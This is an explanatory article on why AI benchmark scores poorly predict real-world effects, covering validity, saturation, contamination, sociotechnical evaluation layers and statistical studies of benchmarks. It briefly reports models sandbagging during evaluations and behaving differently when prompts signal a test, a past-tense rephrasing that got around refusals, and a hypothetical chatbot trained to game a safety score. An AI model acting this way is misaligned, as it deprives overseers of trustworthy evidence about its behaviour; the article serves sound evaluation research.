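# AI Safety Assessment Beyond Benchmarks: Predicting the Effects of AI on People and Society

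## What benchmarks measure and what a safety assessment must predict

An AI safety assessment is an evidence-based judgement about the harm an AI system may cause once people use it. Developers make one before they release a new model (the trained program at the core of a chatbot or other AI product), and a growing number of governments now test models too. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use mainly to compare AI models. A benchmark score records how a model did on a test, but an assessment has to predict events outside the test: how the model will respond to requests nobody wrote down in advance, what people will do with its answers, and what will happen when millions of people do this at once.

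### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark consists of questions or tasks, called test items, and a rule for marking the answers. Multiple-choice items have an answer key. For open-ended items, a human expert or a second language model marks each answer against written criteria. The final score combines all the marks into one number.

A hypothetical benchmark has five programming tasks. A model attempts each task four times, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and software checks whether each program works. The model succeeds four times on the first task, three times on the second, once each on the third and fourth, and never on the fifth. Nine of the twenty attempts work, so the average score is 45%. The score is 80% if a task counts as solved when at least one attempt works, and 20% if all four must work.

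The model's answers are the same in all three cases, and which score matters depends on the concern. The 80% better describes the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until something works, while the 20% is more relevant to a hospital that needs the right answer every time. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they want to measure and to report the score's uncertainty. The network includes testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In this example the uncertainty would be very large, because a single task moves the 80% up or down by 20 points.

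Developers and officials rely on benchmark scores because they are quick to obtain and easy to compare. Software can mark thousands of answers in the same way for every model, before the public uses the product. The US standards agency NIST describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

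According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of the rules in these frameworks take an if-then form, so test results can decide what a company does. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company adds security measures and restricts access.

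Governments have begun to work in a similar way. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is a good indicator of danger.

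### From a score to a harm

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its *capability* is what it can do when people prompt and equip it well, such as state the safe maximum dose of every common painkiller. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do in a given situation, such as name a dose without first asking whether the patient has liver disease. Automated benchmarks mostly measure capability, but a chatbot that is able to ask about liver disease may not usually do so.

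A *hazard* is an event or activity that could cause harm, here a wrong dose on a patient's screen. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An *impact* is a change, good or bad, that the system causes in people's lives or in institutions. A poisoning is an impact, and so is sparing a worried parent a night-time trip to hospital.

Several steps separate the score from the impact. The score is evidence about how the chatbot will answer real patients. The answer influences what a patient does. Whether anyone is harmed or benefits depends on what the patient does and on the patient's weight, illnesses and other medicines.

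A benchmark score alone cannot predict how many people a chatbot will injure, because that also depends on how people use its answers. Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medication doses scores 98% on a test and also gets 2% of real questions wrong. Out of a million questions, it answers 20,000 incorrectly. If one in ten patients who receive a wrong answer acts on it without checking, 2,000 take a wrong dose, and if 1% of them are injured, there are 20 injuries. If half of the patients act without checking, there are 100 injuries, though the test score is still 98%. Both totals assume that the error rate on the test carries over to real conversations, which it may well not do.

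CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts evaluations by how far along this chain they reach. In its terms, model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs to test whether it is capable of something, while contextual safety evaluations test whether it is useful to somebody. For biological weapons, a benchmark can measure how accurately a model answers questions about pathogens, and a contextual study can measure whether people with the model plan an attack faster than people without it. Neither observes the final step, an actual attack, so both results are proxies for the risk, though the study of planners is a step closer to it.

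### Validity, saturation and contamination

Psychologists call a quality they cannot observe directly, such as reading ability, a construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl formalised the idea, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI, where the construct is usually a supposed capability such as mathematical reasoning.

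A multiple-choice benchmark may measure the ability to eliminate wrong answers when its makers claim to measure knowledge. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates this with the capital of Laos. A reader who has never heard of Vientiane could not name it from memory, but could pick it from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Batalis, a biochemist, sees the same gap in safety tests, where finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. Unclear definitions of what is being measured are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition or gave none.

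*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test result predicts a later outcome outside the test. A driving test has it if drivers who pass with few faults later have fewer accidents. For AI benchmarks, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses performance in real-world deployment as the outcome. Construct validity does not guarantee predictive validity. An exam could measure a model's medical knowledge perfectly and still be a poor predictor of the health of the model's users, if those users describe their symptoms badly.

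Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Saturation* means that scores are close to the maximum. When three rival models score 97%, 98% and 98%, the benchmark no longer shows which is the strongest. If it tests a dangerous skill, the next model may be far more dangerous and score the same. *Contamination* means that test questions were in the training data. For example, a model trained on a web page with the answer key may repeat answers that it could not have worked out. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to Bengio and colleagues. Keeping the questions private makes contamination less likely, but outsiders then cannot inspect them and judge whether they test the right thing.

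### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. They attribute it to three limits of testing.

Many tests mismeasure the abilities they are meant to test. Multiple-choice formats let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates scores. Tests can also underestimate ability, so a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. To test some dangerous capabilities fully, evaluators would have to prompt the model to do dangerous work, such as parts of weapons development. A clumsy prompt can also hide an ability that a more skilful user would bring out. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

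Benchmark scores can also fail to predict real behaviour. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. That may be too strong for this case, because researchers found the errors by looking for them, and a developer could presumably have used the right test to find what the standard benchmarks missed before release. Another study followed medical models through more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong scores. This evidence is more relevant because it comes from real use, but it shows only that a good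 score does not guarantee safe answers. How misleading the scores were depends on how frequent the unsafe answers were and what rate people had expected from the scores.

Finally, benchmarks can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. After developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests, researchers found that rephrasing a request in the past tense could be enough to get around the refusal. Developers can add past-tense requests to the next test, but a general-purpose model has too many different uses for any list of tests to cover. This limit would remain even if every existing benchmark were valid.

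The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends in December 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, but the same measurement problems remain. In July 2026, the International Network was still warning evaluators about saturation, contamination and models that behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to make decisions about AI without conclusive evidence, a position Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Early rules based on limited evidence may turn out useless or harmful and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. AI makes the choice harder than usual because the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years, and because developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and the safety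 problems they encountered.

The dilemma partly explains why people rely so heavily on benchmarks. Scores are available on the day of release, while evidence about what happened to users takes months to gather, and evidence about jobs or institutions can take years. The evidence that is available in time is therefore the least direct evidence of impact.

In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the models would not have helped an attacker, the safeguards presumably caused legitimate biologists some needless inconvenience, but waiting for conclusive proof of the danger might have meant waiting for an attack. If-then commitments make such decisions easier by fixing in advance how a developer will respond to a given test result. However, a test that does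 not measure the intended risk will trigger the response too late or for no reason.

### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks "Is this model safe?" may want a prediction about the model's behaviour, its users or society. The medicine chatbot is an example of how much the answers can differ.

The behaviour of the released model consists of its outputs. Evaluators can estimate the share of real conversations in which the chatbot will state a wrong dose by studying the model alone, provided that their test conversations resemble the ones patients will have.

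Predicting how an AI system will help or harm its users requires a comparison with what they would otherwise have done. For a medical chatbot, this means finding out whether patients who consult it take safer doses than patients who read the leaflet, search the web or ring a pharmacist. A chatbot could be more accurate than the leaflet and still leave its users worse off if they trusted it when they would otherwise have called a doctor. Accuracy figures for the chatbot therefore cannot show whether its users are better off. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together.

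Social change involves groups, markets and institutions. If most of a country consults the same chatbot, pharmacies may cut staff or close even if the chatbot never states a wrong dose, and people without a smartphone may have nobody to ask. Widespread use also changes how errors spread, because thousands of pharmacists make different mistakes at different times, whereas one fault in a model that underlies many products can affect all their users at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, the social impact of a given level of capability depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them and how others respond.

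## Why the effect of an AI system depends on its users and surroundings

If a chatbot states the same wrong dose to a pharmacist and to a worried parent, the pharmacist will probably notice and the parent may not. The model behaves identically both times, so studying it alone could not reveal this difference in outcome. Researchers call AI systems *sociotechnical* because people and machines together determine what the technology does.

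The argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a system by listing how each component could fail and adding up the results to judge the safety of the whole. This works for a hazardous material moving through a fixed process but poorly for software, which people can use in so many ways that an accident can happen while every component works as designed. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies this reasoning to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video.

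### Three layers of evaluation

Their framework sorts evaluations into three layers by what evaluators study. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. Evaluators use benchmarks, human graders and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. This layer also includes propensities, such as how often a model repeats a stereotype, so its name is a little misleading.

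The *human interaction* layer covers the people who use a system or encounter its outputs. Evaluators study this layer by running experiments, interviewing users or monitoring how people use a product. Some effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take months to develop, so evaluators would not see them in a single laboratory session.

The *systemic impact* layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Its methods include trial releases in one hospital or company, studies of economic data, and forecasts. Some effects at this layer are too small to detect in any one user. If an AI writing assistant steers everybody slightly towards the same ideas, no single essay is much worse, but a country's essays may become noticeably more alike.

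The layers match the three predictions about the medicine chatbot: how the model will behave, how its users will fare and how society will change. Researchers need not study them in that order. Economists can study the effects of a comparable technology before a new model exists, and a developer can keep testing the model's outputs long after release.

Weidinger and colleagues also suggest who should do the assessment. Developers know the most about the model, companies that build products on it can see how customers behave, and governments and other outside bodies are best placed to study its effects on society. This division is sensible, but it may leave nobody with all the evidence. For example, a health ministry that sees more poisonings cannot trace them to a chatbot unless the company shares its usage data.

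### Misinformation at each layer

The 2023 paper's most detailed example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model produces false statements. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. Other tests compare a model's statements with Wikipedia, or ask human markers whether a cited source supports them, though the markers do not judge whether the source is reliable. Evaluators can attribute an error rate to a particular model only at this layer, and they can do so before anyone is exposed to the errors.

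Factual accuracy is a poor measure of how likely content is to mislead people. A fake video of a cat scuba diving will fool hardly anyone, while a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool thousands. Automated realism scores do not solve this problem, because they often disagree with human judgements of quality.

Evaluation at the human interaction layer examines whether people believe a falsehood. Experimenters can test whether people can tell real material from synthetic, or measure their opinions before and after they read it. Several studies cited in the 2023 paper found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Other research found that when some items carry a warning label, people may trust the unlabelled items more. Tests of the model's outputs could not reveal this effect, because the labels change only how people read the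 items.

At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or measure how much online content is synthetic. They can also detect harm to people who were never deceived. For example, as convincing fakes become common, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. An experiment on whether readers believe false articles would miss this effect. But trust in the media rises and falls for many reasons, so it is hard to establish how much of a change AI has caused, and researchers get the evidence after the harm has happened.

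An incident in May 2023 involved all three layers. An AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Testing the image generator could have shown that it makes realistic images of explosions, and an experiment could have measured how many viewers believe them. To anticipate the fall in share prices, an evaluator would also have needed to consider how newsrooms check pictures and how traders react to news. The surroundings presumably also limited the damage, since the fall was brief.

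### How much of this evaluators have studied

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for a general audience, reports that 85.6% of these were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. These percentages show where researchers had put their effort, but they count each published method once whatever its quality, and one good trial with real users may reveal more than a dozen benchmarks.

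For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the same group then searched academic databases and policy organisations' websites more systematically. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and again found few that looked beyond the model. They attribute this partly to habit, since AI researchers know benchmarks well and often assume they can test a system apart from its context.

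*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the larger collection for the finding that less than 6% of evaluations considered human interaction and less than 10% considered broader context. This reverses the order of the two smaller layers in the earlier count. The new figures are close to the earlier ones with the labels exchanged, so the labels may have been swapped by mistake. It is therefore uncertain which of the two layers is smaller, but in both counts roughly 85% of evaluations are at the level of the model.

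*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the newest related count, but it does not update these shares because it deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, and covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result), developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the method, because the team found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic but scored developers on all seven, whether or not they had tested them.

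Companies that had already shown they could report on bias and environmental impact came to do so less often and in less detail. One employee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run only evaluations that help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. If so, companies have even less reason to study effects on society, which cost more to measure and mostly fall on people other than their customers.

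Research at the human interaction layer has grown since 2023. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a small but increasing number of studies that use real chat logs or simulated users. Most evaluations still judged single responses to prompts written by researchers, and those with longer conversations tended to assume a malicious user. Both kinds would miss an ordinary person who gradually comes to rely on a chatbot.

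### Lessons from medicines and cars

Google DeepMind adopted the framework in its own testing. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company assessed Gemini, its main family of models. The paper acknowledges that testing a model in isolation does not show whether a user who receives false information will believe it or spot the error, and recommends experiments with people and studies of social and economic effects.

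In 2024, the company's evaluators still relied mainly on fixed, automatically marked benchmarks, supplemented by human testers and outside experts. They concentrated on outputs that might lead to harm later. The report thus shows that a leading developer accepted the argument for wider evaluation, but that its own practice fell well short of it.

One reason for the distance is the Collingridge dilemma. Developers can change a technology most easily while it is new, but its effects become clear only after many people have adopted it. To address this, the 2024 report proposes evaluating repeatedly, with rough indicators during training and more direct measurements after release.

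Weidinger, Raji and colleagues look to older industries for a way to connect the early and late measurements. Drug makers test medicines in stages before approval, and doctors, patients and manufacturers then report side effects to public databases. Reports to one such database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, and officials issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Similar feedback could improve AI benchmarks. If monitoring shows that programmers often misunderstand working code written by AI, evaluators can start testing whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

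Evaluators can change what they measure, as the history of car safety shows. Safety campaigns first focused on drivers' mistakes. Attention later turned to how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and European rules eventually added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. According to the 2025 paper, much of the progress came from public agencies with the money and authority to run tests and enforce standards, and AI evaluation mostly lacked such agencies.

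The 2025 paper acknowledges that the comparison with medicines has a limit. A drug trial studies one treatment for one condition, whereas developers build generative AI for an open-ended range of uses. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, and a person's relationship with a chatbot may change over months. A trial of a chatbot for one purpose therefore supports only a narrow conclusion about the product.

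### Three ways in which a good score misleads

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies three recurring reasons why AI systems that score well on benchmarks disappoint their users. Its cases come from education, software, healthcare and law.

*Proxy displacement* occurs when people treat something easy to measure as the thing they care about. An American healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs, and its users treated high cost as a sign of great medical need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score. Even perfect cost predictions could have directed help to the wrong people.

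*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. A student who solves more problems with an AI tutor may have learned nothing they can use without it. Users of one mental health chatbot had fewer symptoms after two or three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found only weak and inconsistent evidence of longer-term benefit.

*Distributional concealment* occurs when an average hides a group that does badly. For instance, personalised learning software can raise a school's average score while students who started with low marks gain much less than their classmates. The healthcare algorithm is another example, since its overall accuracy did not show how it treated Black patients.

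These cases do not prove that the gap between scores and usefulness is systematic, though Mondal and Bhardwaj believe they do. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they selected the cases, and they give the total as 28, 25 or 24 in different places. Several cases concern older prediction software, including the healthcare algorithm. In at least one case, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer the harm from studies showing that effortful recall strengthens memory, reasoning that AI-written summaries remove the effort. The cases do show that good scores and bad outcomes can occur together in several professions. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need a sample of AI deployments chosen without regard to the outcome, including those in which the benchmark predicted well.

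### Utility as a change in what people can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure *utility*, which they define as a change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

utility = capability after using the AI system − capability before using it

Capability here means the person's ability, not the model's. It depends on who the person is, what they want to achieve, where they use the system and when the result is measured. It may also include several measures, such as speed, accuracy and safety. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they ever used the system, which is the right baseline for lasting change. It can also mean what they can do without help at the time of measurement, which isolates the immediate value of the assistance.

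The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a company with 80 senior and 20 junior programmers introduces an AI assistant. It gives everyone 100 tasks before the introduction, and two comparable sets six months later, one with the assistant and one without. The invented results are:

| Group | Solved before | Solved after six months, without AI | Solved after six months, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
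| 80 seniors | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| 20 juniors | 40 | 30 | 55 |

If the company compares only the first and last columns, both groups have gained 15 tasks and the assistant looks equally good for both. But in unaided ability, seniors have gained 5 tasks and juniors have lost 10. The average change in unaided ability is still positive, because (80 × 5 − 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 2. A manager who sees only this average will not learn that the juniors, a fifth of the staff, have become worse at doing their job without the assistant.

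With the other baseline, the juniors appear to benefit most. The assistant adds 25 tasks to what they can now do alone, compared with 10 for the seniors. But the juniors could have solved 10 of those 25 tasks by themselves six months earlier. Measured this way, a product can appear more valuable because its users have lost skill.

Even the change in unaided ability may be misleading, because junior programmers normally improve with practice. If the assistant's users went from 40 tasks to 30 while similar juniors who never had it went from 40 to 48, the assistant left its users 18 tasks behind, but a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of only 10. Mondal and Bhardwaj recognise the need for such comparisons and recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and both together. For a hospital alarm that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the useful test is whether it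 identifies patients whom doctors are not already treating.

They also warn against combining all the results into one score. A company deciding whether to buy the assistant will want a single number, and it can get one by weighting each group and measurement. Choosing the weights means deciding how much harm to juniors is acceptable in exchange for faster work by seniors, and the final score hides that value judgement.

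### Goodhart's law

Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. AI developers run many benchmarks repeatedly during training and keep the changes that raise the scores, a practice called hill-climbing. At first, a high score may well indicate a better model. But some of these changes raise the score without improving anything else, and as they accumulate, the score becomes a less reliable sign of the model's quality.

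Suppose a safety test gives the medicine chatbot a point whenever it advises the patient to see a doctor. The developer trains the chatbot to end every answer with this advice. The score rises to 100%, but patients, including the few who urgently need a doctor, soon learn to skip the last line. This problem is different from contamination, because the chatbot has never seen the test questions and would get full marks on new ones of the same kind.

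Google DeepMind responds by separating two kinds of test. *Development evaluations* guide engineers as they improve a model, while *assurance evaluations* use prompts the engineers have not seen and inform the decision to release it. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues went further and recommended that independent organisations keep some tests secret from developers altogether. Secrecy makes it harder to optimise a model for a test, but it would not help in the medicine example unless the testers also changed the scoring criteria.

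Evaluations with real people can be distorted in the same way. If a developer optimises for how well informed users feel, it may end up with a chatbot that sounds confident and agrees with them. It would be harder to raise scores this way on tests of what users actually know, but those tests take longer and cost more.

### Whether an assessment with context can ever finish

If effects depend on the user, the purpose, the place and the time, the number of situations to test has no obvious limit. Twenty uses, ten groups of users and ten languages make 2,000 combinations. A trial with 200 people for each would need 400,000 participants, and the developer might replace the model before the researchers had recruited them. The results would also be difficult to compare, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks. If one team studies a model with nurses in Nairobi and another studies a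 rival model with law students in Ohio, nobody can tell from the results which model is safer.

Weidinger and colleagues, who advocate evaluating AI systems in context, concede that evaluation is always incomplete. They write that long observation of real workplaces is more realistic than automated tests but costs more. Even automated tests are no longer cheap. In 2022, running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

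They suggest starting with the uses that could do the most harm and mapping the steps a person would take, which product designers call a critical user journey. With the medicine chatbot, a parent might ask about a feverish child, be told a dose, measure it out and decide whether to call a doctor. An evaluator can test that journey thoroughly and skip low-risk uses such as writing birthday poems. This makes the work finite, but it depends on someone correctly guessing which uses are dangerous.

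Mondal and Bhardwaj hope to reduce the cost of evaluation with simulated users and with cheap tests designed for a particular group and goal. They accept that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the model under test, so they would first check it against data from real deployments. This condition is sound, but it means someone must do the expensive field study before anyone can trust the simulated users. They also argue that evaluation costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Their hand-picked failures cannot establish this, because they include no estimate of how many failures an evaluation would have caught.

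Car safety testers keep results comparable by putting every car model through the same few collisions, even though drivers can crash in many other ways. AI evaluators could likewise agree on a few high-risk scenarios and run every system through them with similar groups of people. Developers would then have a reason to optimise for those scenarios, so evaluators would have to change them from time to time and check the results against accidents in real use.

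The objection is therefore a reason not to demand a complete assessment, but it is not a reason to leave out context. An evaluator who tests a medicine chatbot with parents asking about fever can reach a useful conclusion about that use without studying every other one. That conclusion does not extend to teenagers who ask the same chatbot about dieting, so monitoring after release has to cover untested uses. Benchmarks still have a role, and even Mondal and Bhardwaj would keep them for tracking progress and for low-stakes decisions.

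## Statistical studies of what benchmark scores measure and predict

Researchers can test benchmarks without studying users, either by examining how developers designed and justified a benchmark or by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and looking for patterns. This costs far less than field research, and several large studies of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026.

### Audits of benchmark design

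*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit, covering 445 language-model benchmarks. It found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. The team searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for those that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each one. Of the selected papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, but even an argument that the design reflected what users want could count. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without such estimates or tests, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is a real difference or luck.

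At least a quarter of the benchmark makers chose some or all of their questions because they were easy to obtain. Choosing questions this way can distort a score even when every answer in the key is correct. For example, examiners who ban calculators pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on their exam does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A benchmark may be good even if its makers offered no evidence that it is, but its users cannot tell.

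Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They were mainly interested in whether a benchmark can still separate the best models, so their index compares the first and fifth models on each leaderboard:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

The standard error is roughly how large a difference chance alone would produce. An index near 1 means the top models are too close to tell apart, and an index near 0 means they clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues define high saturation as an index of 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

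That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. A benchmark with more questions has a smaller standard error, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. With the square root, the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their own data using the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed. Their data are therefore better evidence of which benchmarks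 are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

The study also found that keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. Chance could explain that difference, but age remained one of the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers accounted for other properties.

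Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) audited 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched machine-learning, language-technology and AI-ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers with safety-related keywords, read the abstracts and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches revealed no new design patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. One team member coded each benchmark and another checked the result. This procedure is better suited to finding the range of practices than to measuring how common each one is, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

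They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that the makers had defined in advance, as expected of fixed sets of tasks. A more serious weakness is that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. If one medicine chatbot overstates a dose by a tenth in 2% of conversations and another overstates it tenfold in 2%, a pass rate makes them look equally safe. In addition, 68% of the benchmarks test only single exchanges.

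### Factor analysis and the dominance of one ability

Audits examine how people made a benchmark. To find out what the scores have in common, researchers use factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for exam and intelligence-test results. Pupils who do well in physics usually do well in chemistry and, to a lesser degree, in history. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such patterns. It treats each score as a sum:

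score = (weight × factor 1) + (weight × factor 2) + … + a part specific to that test

If one factor explains nearly all the correlation among pupils' marks, a pupil's average contains most of the information in the separate marks. If the science marks are still correlated after the analyst accounts for that factor, a second factor is needed. Researchers name the factors themselves, so calling one "general ability" is their interpretation.

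*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this to AI models and benchmarks instead of pupils and exams. The data came from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Zhu selected twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

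In Zhu's factor analysis, every benchmark correlated positively with every other. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors selected only one, and when Zhu extracted three, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Good scores on twelve benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence about a model than twelve independent results would. Indices that merge many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rely on this pattern of correlation.

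The first factor may partly reflect the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on unrelated skills can rise together, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every score, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

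### GDPval and the prediction of economic scores

Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that their tasks resemble paid work. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval. For example, two models might each draft a legal brief from the same instructions, and a judge would pick the better draft. After many such comparisons, each model receives an Elo rating, as in chess. By the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The rating measures how a model's work compares with other models' work, but not whether a client could use it. The other three economic benchmarks test AI agents on multi-step tasks in command-line computing and customer service.

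A company choosing an AI system for office work would like to know whether these benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss. Under the rule that Zhu had fixed beforehand, they did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then tried a second approach, called leave-one-benchmark-out prediction:

1. Hide one economic benchmark, say GDPval, and keep the other eleven.
2. Use four-fifths of the configurations to work out a formula that predicts GDPval scores from the other scores.
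3. Predict the GDPval scores of the remaining fifth and measure the errors. Repeat until every configuration has had its turn.
4. Compare a formula that uses only the average of the eleven scores with one that uses three factors extracted from them.

The three factors predicted economic scores slightly better than the average alone, accounting for 81% of the variation rather than 77%. Zhu measured the difference as a reduction in mean squared error of 0.037, on a scale where predicting the average economic score every time would give an error of about 1. The 95% interval for the reduction, 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

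However, the result depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores. With these, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Ridge regression had the smallest errors, which is a reason to prefer it, and 96 configurations may have been too few for the tree-based methods. But the analysis plan had not specified a method, so the advantage of several factors remains tentative.

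Three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more (0.048 on average), so the improvement is not specific to economic benchmarks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the test does not show how well academic scores alone would predict it.

Most importantly, Zhu predicted scores from other scores. The data include no real-world outcomes, such as a company's output, a customer's satisfaction or a maintainer's decision to accept an AI-written software patch that passes its tests, so they cannot be used to test whether benchmark scores predict such outcomes. Zhu acknowledges this limit. It also applies to the closest related study, in which Wan and colleagues tested whether occupation-specific benchmarks predict GDPval ratings better than general benchmarks do.

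### Whether tests of the same quality agree

If two tests of the same quality disagree, at least one of them is measuring it inaccurately. Psychologists call agreement between such tests *convergent validity*, and they call weaker agreement between tests of different qualities *discriminant validity*. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, discarded eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the remaining 48 rank the models.

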